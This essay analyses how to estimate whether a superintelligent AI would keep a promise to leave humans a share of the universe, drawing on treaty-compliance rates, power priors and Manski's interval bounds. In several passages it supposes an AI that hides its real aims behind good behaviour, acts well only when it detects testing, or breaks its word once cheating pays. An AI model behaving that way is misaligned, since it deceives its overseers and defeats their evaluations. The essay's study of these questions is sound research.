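Evidence can even drive people further apart. In the essay's example, a new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. One camp concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than humans' ability to control them, and raises its estimate of the risk. Another expects the discovery to finally make regulators act, and lowers its estimate. Similarly, if an AI kept an inconvenient promise, one observer could take it as a sign of honesty while another suspected the AI was waiting for a better time to break its word.

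The essay's mathematics assumes, but does not show, that the theories predict the same evidence. One could object that debates about AI rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, many of which people can check today. The essay answers that even a large amount of evidence is useless unless the theories disagree about it. That is true, but theories of promise-keeping probably do disagree about some things researchers could test, such as whether a model's commitments survive further training.

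The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event and on which way it should move everyone's estimate. For promises, the event might be a model honouring its predecessor's commitment even when this significantly sets back its own goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a weak AI's good behaviour hides its real aims, would have little reason to agree that this should raise the estimate. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives their view some formal support by showing that when a model can detect cues that it is being tested, good behaviour in the tests is compatible with many different underlying dispositions. The camps could more easily agree to lower their estimates if models regularly broke their predecessors' promises even under observation.

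The essay also argues that no finite stretch of history can establish a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might always recover later. A milder version of this problem applies to a promise to leave humans a share of the universe forever. A single breach proves that the AI broke the promise, but no amount of good conduct proves that the AI will always keep it. A promise with an end date avoids this problem.

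### Why 50% is not neutral

Estimating a 50% chance that the AI will keep its promise is a substantive claim, even if someone chooses that number only because they think treaties are uninformative and the AI will either do so or not. It implies, for example, that humans should accept the bargain whenever a kept promise would be worth more than twice as much to them as refusing.

The probability we assign also depends on how we describe the possibilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain and we have no idea which. If we treat the three as equally likely, the probability of France is one third. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", it rises to one half, although we have learned nothing. In the same way, if we divide the outcomes of a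 promise equally into "kept or broken", the probability that it is kept is 50%, but if we divide them into "kept in full, kept in part or broken", the probability that it is kept in full is 33%.

Changing the time period has a much larger effect. Suppose we put a uniform prior on the AI's chance of keeping its promise for a century, so that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The average is 50%. If we instead put a uniform prior on its chance of keeping the promise in any one year, and assume that this chance stays the same from year to year, the average chance of a full century of compliance is 1/101, or about 1%. Both priors seem to express ignorance about the same AI.

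Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Anyone who can properly assign equal probabilities must already know which list of possibilities to divide equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes a related distinction between the balance of the evidence and its weight, meaning how much of it there is. We might assign 50% both to heads on a coin that has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses and to an AI that nobody has studied keeping its agreements, but only the coin's figure is based on evidence.

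### Counting treaties at a discount

One can still start from a uniform prior and give the treaties only partial credit. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose states made 150 promises and kept 100, close to the two-thirds found for wartime alliances, and each promise counts as only a fraction, a, of a promise by an AI.

Statisticians call this a power prior. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* describes its use to carry results from a drug trial in adults over to one in children. A uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one kept promise and one broken one, so the estimate is

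(1 + 100a) / (2 + 150a)

The table gives the results for several weights. The standard deviation measures roughly how far the AI's true compliance rate could easily be from the estimate, and the last column shows the estimate after one comparable AI has broken its promise.

| Weight a | Treaties count as | Estimate | Standard deviation | After one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 cases | 66% | 4 points | 66% |
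| 0.1 | 15 cases | 65% | 11 points | 61% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 cases | 57% | 23 points | 44% |
| 0 | None | 50% | 29 points | 33% |

Throwing away nine-tenths of the evidence barely changes the estimate, because the remaining 15 cases still easily outweigh the uniform prior, which counts as two. But it widens the spread, so the forecaster should respond more quickly to anything learned about real AIs. For a single decision that cannot wait, the spread makes no difference, because a 57% estimate justifies the same bet however uncertain it is. The spread matters a great deal if humans can run more tests first, since those tests could change an uncertain estimate.

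When the treaty record is given little weight, the estimate depends mostly on the starting point. A pessimist who starts at 10%, with a prior as weak as the uniform prior, would reach 66% if the record is given full weight, 60% at a tenth and 34% at a hundredth. At full weight, the pessimist ends up agreeing with someone who started at 50%, but at a hundredth they are still 23 points apart, more than half of the original 40-point gap.

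Everything therefore depends on a. A review of clinical trial methods, *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, calls the choice essential but often difficult, and that is for patients in the same trial. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the best weight. For a single compliance rate and N past cases, it is

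a = 1 / (2ND + 1)

Here D measures the gap between the old rate, c, and the new one, p:

D = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

With a compliance rate (c) of two-thirds across 150 treaties (N), the treaties should count as about 39 cases if the AI's true rate is 60%, about 8 if it is 50% and about one if it is 20%. Collecting more treaties hardly helps. If the AI's rate is 50%, even a million treaties should count as no more than 9 cases. Giving past cases too much weight can make forecasts much less accurate. In one of Reznik's examples, a forecaster has 1,000 past cases with a success rate of 30%, but the new rate is actually 50%. Over some 4,000 forecasts, the total penalty for inaccuracy is 67 if the old cases get full weight and about 3 if they get the best weight, roughly half a percent.

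However, the formula requires p, which is what the forecaster wants to estimate. Reznik suggests judging the gap from how much several past studies differ from one another, and adds that a rough guess is usually enough. For treaties, the gap can be large. States honoured defence alliances in 61% of the tests before 1945 and 14% of those afterwards. With a gap that large, a forecaster predicting the later tests should have counted the 59 earlier ones as less than one case, although the formula is only approximate at such small sizes and a few overlapping groups of states dominate the later tests. If states in one era can be such a poor guide to states in the next, there is reason to doubt that they deserve much weight as a guide to machines.

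Reznik's formula is also designed for a series of new cases, in which early results correct later forecasts, but the growing AI's promise comes due only once. Some statisticians estimate the weight from the new data instead of choosing it. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that the usual methods for doing this can reduce the old data's weight to zero but can never raise it to full weight. With no new data, they return whatever the forecaster assumed about the weight.

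### From 13% to 93%

Discounting the treaty evidence always produces a single number, because the starting prior fills in whatever the treaties leave unknown. The economist Charles Manski prefers to leave the unknown part open and give a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) begins with missing data. If only 20% of people answer a survey and 67% of those say yes, the share of the whole population who would say yes is between 13%, if everyone else would say no, and 93%, if everyone else would say yes.

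The same arithmetic works for the AI. As a second illustration, suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to the AI resembling states, with a compliance rate of 67%, and refuses to guess what it would do otherwise. The lowest and highest possible estimates are

0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0 ≈ 13%

0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 93%

The range is 80 points wide because there is an 80% chance that the AI is unlike states. A more precise estimate of the 67% figure would not narrow the range.

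Stronger assumptions would narrow the range. Survey researchers often assume that people who did not answer resemble those who did. The equivalent here is to assume that an AI unlike states would happen to keep 67% of its promises too. That reduces the range to one number, but there is no reason to believe the assumption. Manski's term for this problem is the "law of decreasing credibility", which states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He calls it "wishful extrapolation" when researchers rely on untenable assumptions to reach beyond their data.

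A range this wide can still settle some decisions. Let r be the value to humans of refusing the bargain, as a share of what a kept promise would be worth, and suppose that a broken promise leaves them with nothing. Accepting is better on every estimate in the range if r is below 13%, and refusing is better on every estimate if r is above 93%. *Should you go with your best guess?* discusses a rule of this kind, under which one action is preferable to another only if it does better on every probability the evidence allows. If r is between 13% and 93%, neither action is preferable under this rule.

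Being undecided in this way is different from thinking the two options equally good. If r were 50% and the AI's chance of compliance were known to be 50%, an offer worth 1% more would settle the choice, but it would not if the chance could be anything from 13% to 93%. Humans would still have to choose, and Manski describes two rules for doing so without a single probability. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

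Suppose that r is 40%. Someone following maximin would refuse, because accepting might be worth only 13%. Someone following minimax regret would accept, because refusing could forgo as much as 53 points (93 − 40), while accepting could lose at most 27 (40 − 13). They would accept whenever r is below 53%, the middle of the range. So would a forecaster who assigned 50% to the unknown part, since 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 50% is 53%. Declining to give a probability therefore does not necessarily lead to different behaviour.

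Manski's favourite use of minimax regret is to divide a population, giving some patients one treatment and the rest another so that no mistake affects everybody. Humanity cannot divide the risk from AI this way by letting an AI become supreme over only half the world.

The 0.2 is a judgment, and nothing in the treaty data supports it over other values. At 0.1 the range is 7% to 97%, and at 0.3 it is 20% to 90%. New evidence would move the range but might not narrow it much. With 0.2, a test result twice as likely to come from an AI that will keep its promise would raise the bottom of the range from 13% to 24% and the top from 93% to 97%.

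### Carrying over the causes instead of the rate

Someone could ask why states comply with treaties and then check whether the same reasons would apply to the AI, rather than assume that it would comply at the same rate. Doctors may similarly assume that a drug kills the same bacterium in children as in adults and adjust the dose for body weight, though they seldom assume that children will recover at the same rate. Leeds's predictors of broken alliances, such as a change in a state's power, are an obvious place to start.

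A change in the overall compliance rate can tell us nothing about a superintelligent AI, even if the AI responds to incentives exactly as states do. As an invented example, say states made 100 promises. In 65 cases, the state had more to gain by complying than by cheating, and it complied in 60. In the other 35, it had more to gain by cheating, and it complied in 7. The overall rate is 67%, but an AI that would gain by cheating belongs with the 35, where the rate is 20%. If better enforcement then gave states more to gain by complying in 95 cases out of 100, and compliance within each group stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to about 89%, but the rate that applies to the AI would still be 20%.

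Before we can apply a cause of treaty-breaking among states to an AI, we have to establish that it is a cause. An economic collapse may lead to both a regime change and a broken alliance, in which case the regime change did not break the alliance. Manski distinguishes a study's internal validity (whether its findings are credible for the cases it examined) from its external validity (whether they hold elsewhere). He complains that researchers often sacrifice external validity for internal validity, for example by measuring a policy's effect only on people close to a cut-off in the rules. A careful study of states that had slightly outgrown their partners would have the same weakness if we used it to predict the behavior of an AI that had outgrown everyone.

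Whatever causes governments to keep or break treaties must also work the same way on an AI. This seems reasonable for incentives, since any government or AI that pursues its goals competently will tend to break a promise when breaking it serves those goals better. But that conclusion follows from rational choice theory without any data on treaties. Compliance rates would add a measurement of how strongly real parties respond to a given incentive. That response depends on how well governments judge their interests and how much their officials care about the law, which are the factors least likely to be the same in an AI.

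The 20% in the example is even harder to apply to an AI. It is the most relevant figure for a supreme AI, because it describes promises kept against a party's own interest. But states presumably keep such promises because of voters, courts, habit or conscience, and the AI might have none of these. It might instead have a trained respect for its word, which no state in the data has, so a model of the causes of treaty compliance would not include it.

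Researchers could test whether the causes of treaty compliance also affect whether firms and AIs keep their agreements. They could fit a model to treaties between states, then check whether it predicts which contracts firms break and how AI agents behave when experimenters vary the penalties and the length of the relationship. In experiments by Sajja and colleagues, current AI models broke far fewer contracts when told not to cheat first, or when told they would meet the same partner again. This is promising, but it may show only that models trained on human writing imitate human reasoning about contracts. If the same causes also predicted the behaviour of AIs trained in very different ways, the case for applying them to a superintelligence would be considerably stronger. The experiments would still have to include AIs that could break a promise and believed that nobody would ever be able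 to respond, and it is difficult to give an AI that belief safely unless it is false.
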